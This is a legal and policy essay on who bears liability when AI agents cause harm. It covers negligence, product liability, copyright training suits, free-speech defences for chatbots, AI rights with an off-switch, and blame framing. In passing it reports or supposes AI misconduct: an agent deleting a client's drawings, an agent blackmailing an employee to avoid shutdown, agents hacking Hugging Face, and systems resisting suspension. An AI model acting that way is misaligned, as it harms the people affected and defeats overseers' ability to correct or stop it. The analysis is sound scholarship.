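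Mukherjee and Chang extend the argument to groups of AI agents. In their example, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for the copying or know about it. The developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability chasm". They want courts to close it by tracing the agents' behaviour to human choices, without making AI systems legal persons.

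Matthias's argument depends on what the manufacturer has to predict. Suppose an agent acts outside its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it 200,000 tasks a year. The company cannot predict which tasks will go wrong, but it should expect about twenty to. Insurers likewise can set premiums without knowing which customers will crash their cars.

Negligence law does not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen either, as the case of the exploding paraffin lamp showed. Blycha and colleagues extend this principle to AI agents, arguing that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and so cannot be used to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

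Their argument works well when an agent with permission to delete files deletes the wrong ones, but less well when the harm has no obvious connection with the agent's task or permissions. Any harm is foreseeable if it is described as vaguely as "the agent might do something bad". If the freight company's agent had blackmailed an employee who planned to shut it down, a court would have to decide whether a business using a storage agent should have expected harm of that kind. A few years ago the answer would probably have been no, but each published incident makes a yes more likely.

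Releasing an unpredictable system is also a choice, and the company has full control over it. We don't excuse a drunk driver for hitting someone because he was too drunk to steer. If a developer cannot tell what its system will do, it has a reason to limit what the system can reach or to test it for longer. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, a company that emphasises its system's unpredictability could strengthen the case against it.

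A smaller gap remains when harm occurs despite reasonable care. Suppose the freight company had limited the agent's access, tested it carefully and kept backups, and an unusual series of errors destroyed both the drawings and the backups. The company could foresee some risk of losing data but was not careless, so it would owe nothing in negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. Lawmakers have long faced this problem with dangerous activities, and have often dealt with it by making whoever carries on the activity pay for the harm regardless of fault. This approach requires no new legal person, and it lets a court order somebody to pay even if Matthias is right that in some cases nobody deserves moral blame.

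### The employee who went rogue

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology instead of its makers, argued in 2026 that AI personhood would let a company excuse itself by treating its AI system as an employee who "went rogue". Vicarious liability does not cover everything an employee does, so the company could say that the system had acted outside its job.

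An employer cannot put an act outside an employee's job simply by forbidding it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival bus anyway and caused an accident. The company had to pay because he was trying to win passengers for it, and so was still doing his job, though badly.

Employers have a better defence when the employee was pursuing his own purposes. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. American courts commonly ask whether the employee meant at least partly to serve the employer, but some hold employers liable even without that intent. In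 *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor returning drunk from shore leave opened valves on a dry dock and damaged it. A federal appeals court held the government, his employer, liable even though he was not trying to serve it, because sailors returning drunk are a normal risk of operating ships.

Most AI agents that have caused harm resemble the bus driver more than the auditor. The freight company's agent deleted the drawings to free storage space. California alleges that OpenAI's models take destructive and deceptive actions "to complete their assigned tasks", which would put such actions within the job. An agent also has no off-duty time and no grudge against its manager. The excuse would be more plausible if an agent used its employer's computers for something unrelated to any task, such as copying itself to a stranger's server. But a court that followed *Bushey* might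 still regard this as a normal risk of using such agents.

Treating an AI system as an employee could also make a company liable more often. A victim who sues for negligence must now prove that the company or one of its human employees was careless. If the law treated the agent as an employee who could commit a wrong, the victim would only have to prove that the agent fell below a reasonable standard. The freight company would then have to pay despite its good tests and backups. Heaton reports that Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders use the comparison this way, arguing that Google would be liable for errors by human writers hired to produce its summaries and should not escape liability because it used software.

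Chowdhury's worry is more justified if a company calls the system an independent contractor. A business that hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness unless the business chose the contractor badly, interfered in the work or had a duty it could not delegate. An AI system with its own legal personality and a contract for its services might qualify as a contractor, and its developer could claim to have only supplied it.

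Under Roman law, according to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who had ordered a slave's transaction was liable for all of it. If the slave had acted without orders while managing a fund the master had set aside, creditors could recover only up to the value of the fund. A legislature that adopted this rule for AI agents would give companies a reason to issue vague instructions.

Chowdhury also fears that victims could no longer sue over a faulty product if the law regarded AI as a "being". A legislature could prevent this by stating explicitly that making an AI system liable does not release its developer. Otherwise, defendants would have a serious argument that a person cannot be a product.

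### Products that keep learning

Product liability law used to assume that a product stays much the same after it is sold. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went into circulation.

Suppose a company sells a robotic lawnmower in 2027 that adapts its speed and route to each garden. After two summers, the mower has learned to finish sooner by rounding a hedge at full speed, and it injures a child on the other side. Under the 1985 rule, the manufacturer could argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous over two years of use in one family's garden.

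The new Product Liability Directive greatly weakens that argument, because a product's ability to keep learning counts when a court decides whether it is defective. Under an introductory recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Recitals are not rules in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the rules. The child's lawyers could therefore argue that the mower was defective from the start because its design set no safe limit on what it could learn.

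Under Article 11, the manufacturer can still argue that the defect arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software, a related digital service or a missing safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates to the mower has that control. Selling a mower that can never receive an update might avoid this rule, but the injured person could still argue that the original design was defective.

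The most important remaining defence for AI applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Knowledge held anywhere counts, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A manufacturer is unlikely to succeed by arguing only that learning systems can behave unexpectedly, since everyone in the field knows this. It would have a stronger argument if it could show that no available test would have revealed this particular behaviour, which may be true of large AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. EU countries can exclude this defence in some circumstances, so the result may depend on where the child lives.

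The manufacturer might also show that someone else substantially modified the mower outside the manufacturer's control, and that person may then be liable as a manufacturer. A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was careless. The claimant still has the burden of proof, but a court may presume the defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

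Other countries leave more room for the argument that a system learned by itself. The Hangzhou court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, because it lacks stable qualities that an inspector could check. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. As CTILS explains, a Chinese victim in such a case must therefore prove fault, and a developer can respond by showing that it met the industry's usual standards.

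### Learning as people do

In copyright lawsuits, developers appeal to learning to justify copying millions of books to train a model, not to deny that they shaped its behaviour. Someone who reads a novel and later writes one in a similar style owes the first author nothing, and developers argue that a model learns from books in much the same way.

This comparison appeals to the defendant because it presents a company making copies as a student reading. Copyright restricts copying but not reading, and training requires copies. American law allows some copying as fair use. The two most important considerations in the AI cases have been whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original works.

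Two federal judges in the same California district considered the comparison in the same week. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models, and on 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He likened the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and said it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own work. The authors also feared a flood of competing books, and Alsup replied that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well.

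The comparison did not help Anthropic defend how it had obtained some of the books, since a student who learns from a stolen textbook has still stolen it. The company had bought and scanned many printed copies, which Alsup allowed, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated ones to build a permanent library. Alsup held that training did not excuse the piracy. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

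Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. He agreed that training had a new purpose but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because one person with a language model can quickly produce far more books than a child who learns to write well is likely to produce in a lifetime. He thought this could flood the market so badly that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. Meta still won, because the authors had presented almost no evidence of such harm.

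Chhabria has the better answer on the facts, since the scale of a model's output is the main reason authors fear it. It is less clear whether the law should count that fear. Copyright normally protects a book against copies and close substitutes, but not against competition from new books that copy nothing. Alsup's reasoning would be right about a large number of original novels, even if software wrote all of them.

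The comparison with human learning also fails for memorization. A person who knows a song by heart has not made an illegal copy of it. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, the Regional Court of Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them output the words. OpenAI had argued that the models stored no particular texts and only reflected what they had learned from their training data as a whole. It had also argued that users were responsible for the output because their prompts had produced it, but the court held OpenAI responsible.

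A developer that relies on fair use to defend training on books has to present that training as its own deliberate act, in which it chose the books to give the model particular abilities. If the same model later injures someone, the developer will find it harder to say that the model learned its behaviour by itself.

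## Claiming rights for AI output and AI systems

A company that blames its AI system still has to argue about what the company did and could have foreseen. If it instead shows that a constitutional right protects the system's output, a court may never consider those questions.

In an American lawsuit, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a claim at the outset. The judge assumes that the victim's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy. If it does not, the case ends before the victim's lawyers can demand internal documents or question the defendant's engineers. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, has often produced this result. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed their son's suicide on the music of Ozzy Osbourne. A California appeal court threw out their claim, partly because the songs were protected speech, so no jury considered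 how carefully the record company had behaved.

A right can also defeat a regulation. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and few laws pass that test. A court can suspend the law before it takes effect, and then the company never comes under the duty the law would have imposed.

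### Whose right it is

A company defending its chatbot might rely on the company's own right to speak, arguing that the output expresses choices it made in building the system. *Citizens United* confirmed that companies have a right to speak. The company might instead rely on its users' right to receive speech, regardless of who or what produced it. It could also argue that the chatbot itself has a right to free speech. Commentators often treat these arguments as one, but only the last would require the chatbot to be a legal person.

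In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailing foreign political propaganda into the United States because it violated the intended recipients' First Amendment rights. The First Amendment does not protect foreigners who produce such material abroad, so the decision rested on the rights of the listeners. On this reasoning, a chatbot's output could be protected speech even though the chatbot itself has no rights.

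### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 she sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to the think tank AEI, the company argued that the chatbot's words were speech and did not fall into an unprotected category such as incitement, so every claim had to fail. It also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive that speech, partly because she wanted a court order changing how the chatbot worked.

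Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as saying the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot). They had compared the chatbot with other protected media without showing how it resembled them. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind later.

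Conway accepted part of the company's argument. She allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center, so the company could use its customers' rights against the mother of one of them. She also treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check could therefore count as a defect even if the chatbot's words were protected.

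The law firm Akin Gump titled its summary of the ruling *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company had relied on its users' free speech rights, and nobody had claimed such rights for the chatbot.

Character Technologies sought permission to appeal immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE recounts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties agreed to settle on confidential terms in January 2026, before any appeal court ruled. Conway's order does not bind other judges, but it shows that a lawsuit can survive a speech defence at the outset.

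### OpenAI and xAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. In its formal answer of 25 November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In the same answer, OpenAI argued that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech, that it offers ChatGPT "as is" with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had bypassed its safeguards, according to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026) by the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

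The speech defence could rest on OpenAI's own right to speak or on its users' right to receive ChatGPT's words, and neither requires ChatGPT to have rights. In their answer to a complaint, defendants usually list every defence they might later want, so the inclusion of this one is weak evidence of how much OpenAI relies on it.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, used both rights against a regulation. A Colorado law passed in 2024 requires developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, the company asked a federal court to block it. xAI argues that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act, so Colorado would be forcing it to change its message. It also argues that users have a right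 to receive Grok's answers, since speech "need not be attributable to a speaker with First Amendment rights" to be protected. That second argument explicitly does without AI personhood.

Colorado's law exempts the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI objects that the state is favouring one viewpoint. This objection would not work against a law that only required developers to take reasonable care. xAI also challenges the law's disclosure rules as compelled speech, because they would require it to document how it tests for discrimination and tries to reduce it. American courts accept many duties to disclose facts about products, but if xAI's argument succeeded widely, victims could lose records they need to prove carelessness.

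The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first litigation to limit state regulation of AI. On 27 April, after the state had agreed to a pause, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no ruling on the speech claims by mid-November, so xAI has avoided the duty for now without proving that the law violates anyone's rights.

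A company that claims to speak through its AI system can strengthen the case for holding it responsible for the system's output. To show how much judgement goes into training, xAI imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name a local player as the best in basketball. If developers have that much control over what a model produces, a person harmed by Grok can argue that xAI should have used that control to prevent the harm.

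### Whether companies have it both ways

Stanger and Schneier accuse AI companies of wanting AI output to count as human speech when a state regulates it, but as the machine's own act when someone gets hurt. They call the result "agency without accountability". A company that made both claims about the same output could be accused of bad faith. Four of their examples involve a claim to protection.

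| Company | Claim to protection | Denial of responsibility | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Users have a right to receive the chatbot's words | The chatbot is a service, not a product | Yes |
| OpenAI | The lawsuit would restrain protected speech | ChatGPT comes "as is", and the user got round its safeguards | Yes |
| xAI | Grok's outputs in general are protected speech | A code update, not the model, caused posts praising Hitler | Not clearly; the posts came months before the complaint |
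| Google | Its search results are its own opinion | Its AI summaries merely summarise the web | No |

No one in the five examples clearly called the same output both protected speech and the machine's own doing. Character Technologies and OpenAI did claim free speech protection for output while denying responsibility for its effects, but neither said that the chatbot had acted by itself. Their positions are consistent, since a newspaper can argue that an article is protected and that it did not cause a reader's death. xAI blamed a code update, which is the work of people. Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's words but did not claim a right to free speech.

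A narrower version of the criticism still holds. A company that relies on its own right to speak has to present the output as the result of its choices, as xAI does, and a victim can use that statement against it. A company that relies on its users' rights makes no such admission. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Character Technologies was not the listener and did not seem to claim to be the publisher either, which left its role under the First Amendment unclear. The listeners' right can thus protect output that no company accepts as its own.

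Stanger and Schneier would deny free-speech protection to words that no person chose. They argue that freedom of speech presumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail, and that nobody at a company writes or reads a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave decisions to an AI tool.

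xAI's answer is that people make those choices earlier, when they train and instruct the model. This is convincing for a general policy, such as telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. It is much less convincing for a particular false sentence about a particular person, which xAI neither chose nor wanted. A court could protect the policy from government interference and still make the company pay for the sentence.

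Speech rights are also of little use when an AI system acts rather than talks. Stanger and Schneier note that breaking into a server or deleting an architect's drawings is not speech.

### Google's summaries in Munich

The outcome of the Munich case of the two publishers that Google's AI search summaries had linked to scams depended on who was speaking. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, although the press reported it in June. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and name changes meant to hide who was responsible. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a similar summary still appeared eight days later.

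Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. It wanted to be treated like a search engine, which German courts hold liable for the pages it lists only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges refused because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also saw that Google's argument could leave the publishers with nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false statements.

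Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it, and that a summary users always had to check would not help them much. The publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless, but they asked only for an order to stop. German law would normally require proof of fault for damages.

The court accepted that a foreign company can rely on the right to free expression, but gave Google's right little weight because an algorithm produced the summary, which did not express anyone's convictions. Google therefore bore full responsibility for the statement but had only a weak right to make it, the reverse of what Stanger and Schneier say companies want. The court's position is easier to defend than its reverse, although Google could call it equally one-sided. Businesses often have to answer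 for words that express nobody's beliefs, such as the wrong dose on a medicine label.

The order forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is provisional, and Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

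### The case for protecting listeners

Many free-speech scholars think that American law should protect AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI programs have no constitutional rights of their own, but that users' rights should protect the programs' output. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises Conway for suggesting otherwise. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may give people, and that private litigants could use the threat of lawsuits to make developers remove ideas they dislike.

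China already limits what chatbots can say. xAI notes in its complaint that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek either refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives only answers the government endorses. If AI output had no legal protection, an American state could try to impose similar limits on what chatbots tell people about abortion or elections, and readers would lose the same information as if the state had censored a human writer.

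This is a strong argument against censorship but a weaker one against a claim like Garcia's. A song is the same for every listener, and the singer does not know which of them is in danger, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, and the conversation may show that he is suicidal. Even human speech can lose its protection in such circumstances. Stanger and Schneier cite a Massachusetts case in which a young woman was guilty of manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. A judge could therefore accept that a chatbot's output is speech and still send a wrongful death claim to trial.

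Listeners also have an interest in accurate information, but they could lose a service they value if companies were held liable for every error. Schneier estimates that Google's AI summaries make 16,000 mistakes a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. Most of the errors are harmless, and the figure is too high if some searches produce no summary. If the Munich approach spread, Google might improve the summaries, as Schneier hopes, or withdraw them for searches about people and companies. Withdrawing them would also deprive users of many correct answers.

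### Rights held by the AI system itself

Some people think an AI system might deserve rights for its own sake, for instance if it could suffer. Such rights would protect more than its words, because they could limit what investigators, victims and regulators may do to the system.

In the architect's case, her lawyers would want to read the log and memory of the freight company's agent, and perhaps run the agent again with the same instructions to see whether it deletes the drawings. If the agent had a right to privacy like a person's, the freight company could object on its behalf, as Character Technologies did on behalf of its users. Even if the objection failed, it would help the company because the architect would have to spend time and money responding to it.

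A right to continued existence could block orders to delete an AI model. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data, but a model with this right might be entitled to a hearing first. Even repairing a defective model could lead to a legal dispute, because retraining changes the system that holds the rights.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches but does not let them withhold their records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature that gave rights to AI systems could likewise exclude any right to keep evidence from a court.

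Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari are among those who fear that AI rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law could require an off-switch even for an AI system with fundamental rights. They do not think today's systems qualify for such rights, and they neither advocate nor oppose building systems that would.

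Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between a kill-switch, which destroys the system, and an off-switch, which suspends it while preserving its state and its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, but argue that suspension would not violate it, because the system could resume exactly where it stopped. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty through quarantine and the involuntary commitment of dangerous patients. Humans would keep their right to protection from AI systems.

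Courts would still have to ensure a fair procedure. American judges decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. Alexander and Simon sketch a system that could meet this test:

1. A trusted monitoring system, without personhood, suspends an AI person as soon as it detects agreed signs of danger.
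2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case, with a representative speaking for the suspended system.
3. The board restores the system or keeps it suspended, subject to appeal and regular review, at which the government might have to justify any further suspension.

This is a good answer for emergencies because the suspension comes first and the hearing later. It also gives the system some protection against permanent suspension, which Alexander and Simon accept would amount to deletion. They argue that a capable system might resist suspension less if the law guaranteed its return. That is plausible for a system that values its own survival and trusts the guarantee, but it is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist.

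Alexander and Simon's answer deals less well with evidence. AI persons would have to commit to reporting their own dangerous goals or behaviour, but Alexander and Simon also want to borrow the rights of criminal defendants, which include the right to remain silent. They do not explain which would prevail. They would let an AI person choose its representative in advance and do not exclude its developer, which might want to keep a profitable system running or keep the system's memory out of court. A legislature could bar anyone with a financial interest in the system from representing it.

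The distinction between suspension and deletion could still help victims. Suspending the freight company's agent would remove the danger as quickly as deleting it, without destroying evidence of why the agent deleted the drawings. The agent's memory would remain intact for the architect's lawyers, provided that a court could order the company to hand it over.

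## How describing AI as an agent changes who gets blamed

Most people learn about an AI accident from headlines and company statements, not from court papers. "The agent deleted the drawings" and "the freight company let its software delete the drawings" can describe the same event, but the first leaves out the company. Words such as "rogue", "decided" and "apologised" also suggest that the software has a will or a conscience. If the public blames the software, the company behind it may feel less pressure to compensate victims or change its practices, without ever having to prove in court that the software acted autonomously.

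Small changes in wording can affect how much people think someone should pay for harm. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an earlier experiment about a woman whose candle sets a tablecloth on fire. People who read that she "toppled the candle" assigned her more blame and financial liability than people who read that "the candle toppled". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that saying "the AI decided" similarly makes people seem less in control, but calls for controlled research on how much such language matters.

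People can blame two parties fully for the same harm, so blaming the AI more does not necessarily lead them to blame the company less, as some worry it will.

### Moral outsourcing and the moral crumple zone

Chowdhury's 2018 term "moral outsourcing" describes how humanlike language about AI shifts blame from companies to their technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named a different problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

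In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they did not charge Uber. The driver bore some of the blame because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

With the architect's drawings, moral outsourcing would mean saying that the agent went rogue. In the crumple zone account, the blame would fall on the employee who typed the instruction and supposedly should have been watching. Unlike the employee, the architect might prefer the second account, because an employee's carelessness can make the employer liable too.

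*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) supports Elish's idea. In its experiments, people assigned more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control from an AI system, even if that person had no time or ability to do so. A company could therefore expose its operators to more blame by installing an override that nobody could use fast enough.

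### How xAI and OpenAI described their incidents

After Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, an apology appeared under Grok's own name, as Stanger and Schneier point out. It began "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed a code update. The "we" can only sensibly mean xAI, so the text came close to admitting a company error. But anyone who saw only that Grok, the product, had apologised could think that the wrongdoer had admitted fault, although Grok had nothing to lose by apologising and could not promise to do better.

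After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026). Altman makes the company the subject and places the event inside OpenAI's own testing. The headline of Fatimah's article, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, uses the word "rogue", which is not in Altman's sentence. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also uses the word, while Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) sums up the disclosure as "It was us". Stanger and Schneier call the event a poorly controlled experiment at OpenAI, which attributes the fault to how people ran the test.

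OpenAI thus accepted that the agents were its own. It also promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Neither step was an admission of carelessness, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident while the investigation continued. OpenAI also repeatedly called the incident "unprecedented". Unlike "rogue", that word doesn't imply that the software has a will of its own, but it can also deflect blame from a company, because a new kind of harm sounds like one that nobody could have prevented.

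### Whether people blame the machine

People blame AI systems even when they doubt that doing so makes sense. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. Respondents wanted to punish automated systems that had done harm, though they denied that the systems had mental states. They did not expect the punishment to deter anything or deliver retribution, and they were unwilling to let the systems own the assets needed to pay a fine.

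How much people blame an AI system depends on what they think it chose. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of the system and its user separately, from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the crime, the average was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The ratings were almost the same when the AI chose the goal as well as the method.

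Ownership may limit this effect. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments on property that can act by itself, in which participants never blamed the property more than its owner. The user in Carro and Lagnado's study was only a customer giving an instruction. A company that built and runs the system looks more like an owner, so a finding that users escape blame may not carry over to companies.

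### Whether the company gets less blame

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the most often cited evidence for scapegoating. In the first of its three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much the AI seemed to have a mind on a seven-point scale, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. This was only a correlation, since Joo did not vary how much the AI seemed to have a mind.

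Joo's third study varied how the AI was described. All 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, but some were told that the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. This group again gave the AI a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. Both differences were fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). They were barely significant on a test that looked only for change in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant on the more usual test, which allows for change in either direction. Participants who read about Tony still blamed the company more than the AI.

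Some of this result also arises because people had to divide a fixed total of blame. Suppose someone splits the blame equally between a company and a programmer, then decides that the AI deserves 10%. The company's share might fall from 50% to 45% even though the person is just as angry with it as before. Joo's second study avoided this problem by asking 163 people to rate each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised its rating by about two-thirds of a point. The ratings for the company, the programmer and the government did not fall, and if anything rose slightly.

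Petersen and Almor also used separate ratings, but changed only the language. They had 122 University of South Carolina students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure; in the other, the company had designed a tool that generated the recommendation. Petersen and Almor report that the first wording reduced the company's responsibility, but their study is thin evidence that wording alone protects a company. The effect appears only in a statistical model that accounts for participants' experience with AI. The plain averages point slightly the other way, with the company's responsibility rated 72 out of 100 in the agent version and 69 in the tool version. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have reminded participants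 that the company could pay.

Carro and Lagnado found that people still blame a developer who is at fault, however independent its AI seems. In a further study with 159 participants, they added a developer to the bank story. In one version, the AI followed a criminal instruction, and the developer had released it despite test results showing the danger. In the other, the AI chose the crime itself, and the developer had skipped the tests. Blame ratings for the developer averaged about 78 in the first version and 82 in the second, too small a difference to rule out chance. Mentioning the developer lowered blame of the user but barely affected blame of the AI.

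So people can blame an AI and its maker heavily at the same time, at least when they know what the maker did wrong. Carro and Lagnado did not test cases where the developer's conduct was unclear. Most companies are in that position in the first days after an accident, when calling the AI "rogue" is likely to help them most.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) gives some support to the opposite view. In one of its three studies, the more people blamed either a human or a machine, the less they blamed the other. In all three, blame depended mainly on which of them had broken a norm. However, the human and the machine were acting in the same event, and a company responsible for both might gain nothing from moving blame between them.

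### Outrage at discrimination by algorithms

A company might also escape blame because its AI seems too unlike a person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of biased hiring. In most of them, participants read that either an algorithm or a human recruiter had systematically marked women down. In one study with 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference.

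Three of the studies measured reactions to the company itself, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Company used a human | Company used an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage before learning of the discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Outrage afterwards | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish, with both companies side by side | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| Liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

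The first two rows come from the same 458 people. Discrimination raised outrage by 41 points at the company that used an algorithm and by 49 points at the other company. But outrage at the first company started higher, because people disliked its use of an algorithm at all, and the two companies ended up facing equal outrage. Whether the algorithm protected the company therefore depends on whether one looks at the increase in outrage or the final level, and a company worried about a boycott would care about the final level.

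The gap in liability is the largest of these effects and the closest to a legal judgment. But the 225 participants, all men, were applying a rule that required intentional prejudice. Someone who thinks software cannot dislike women may be applying that rule correctly. Participants might have answered differently if asked whether the company tested its software carefully enough, which is closer to what a negligence claim would require.

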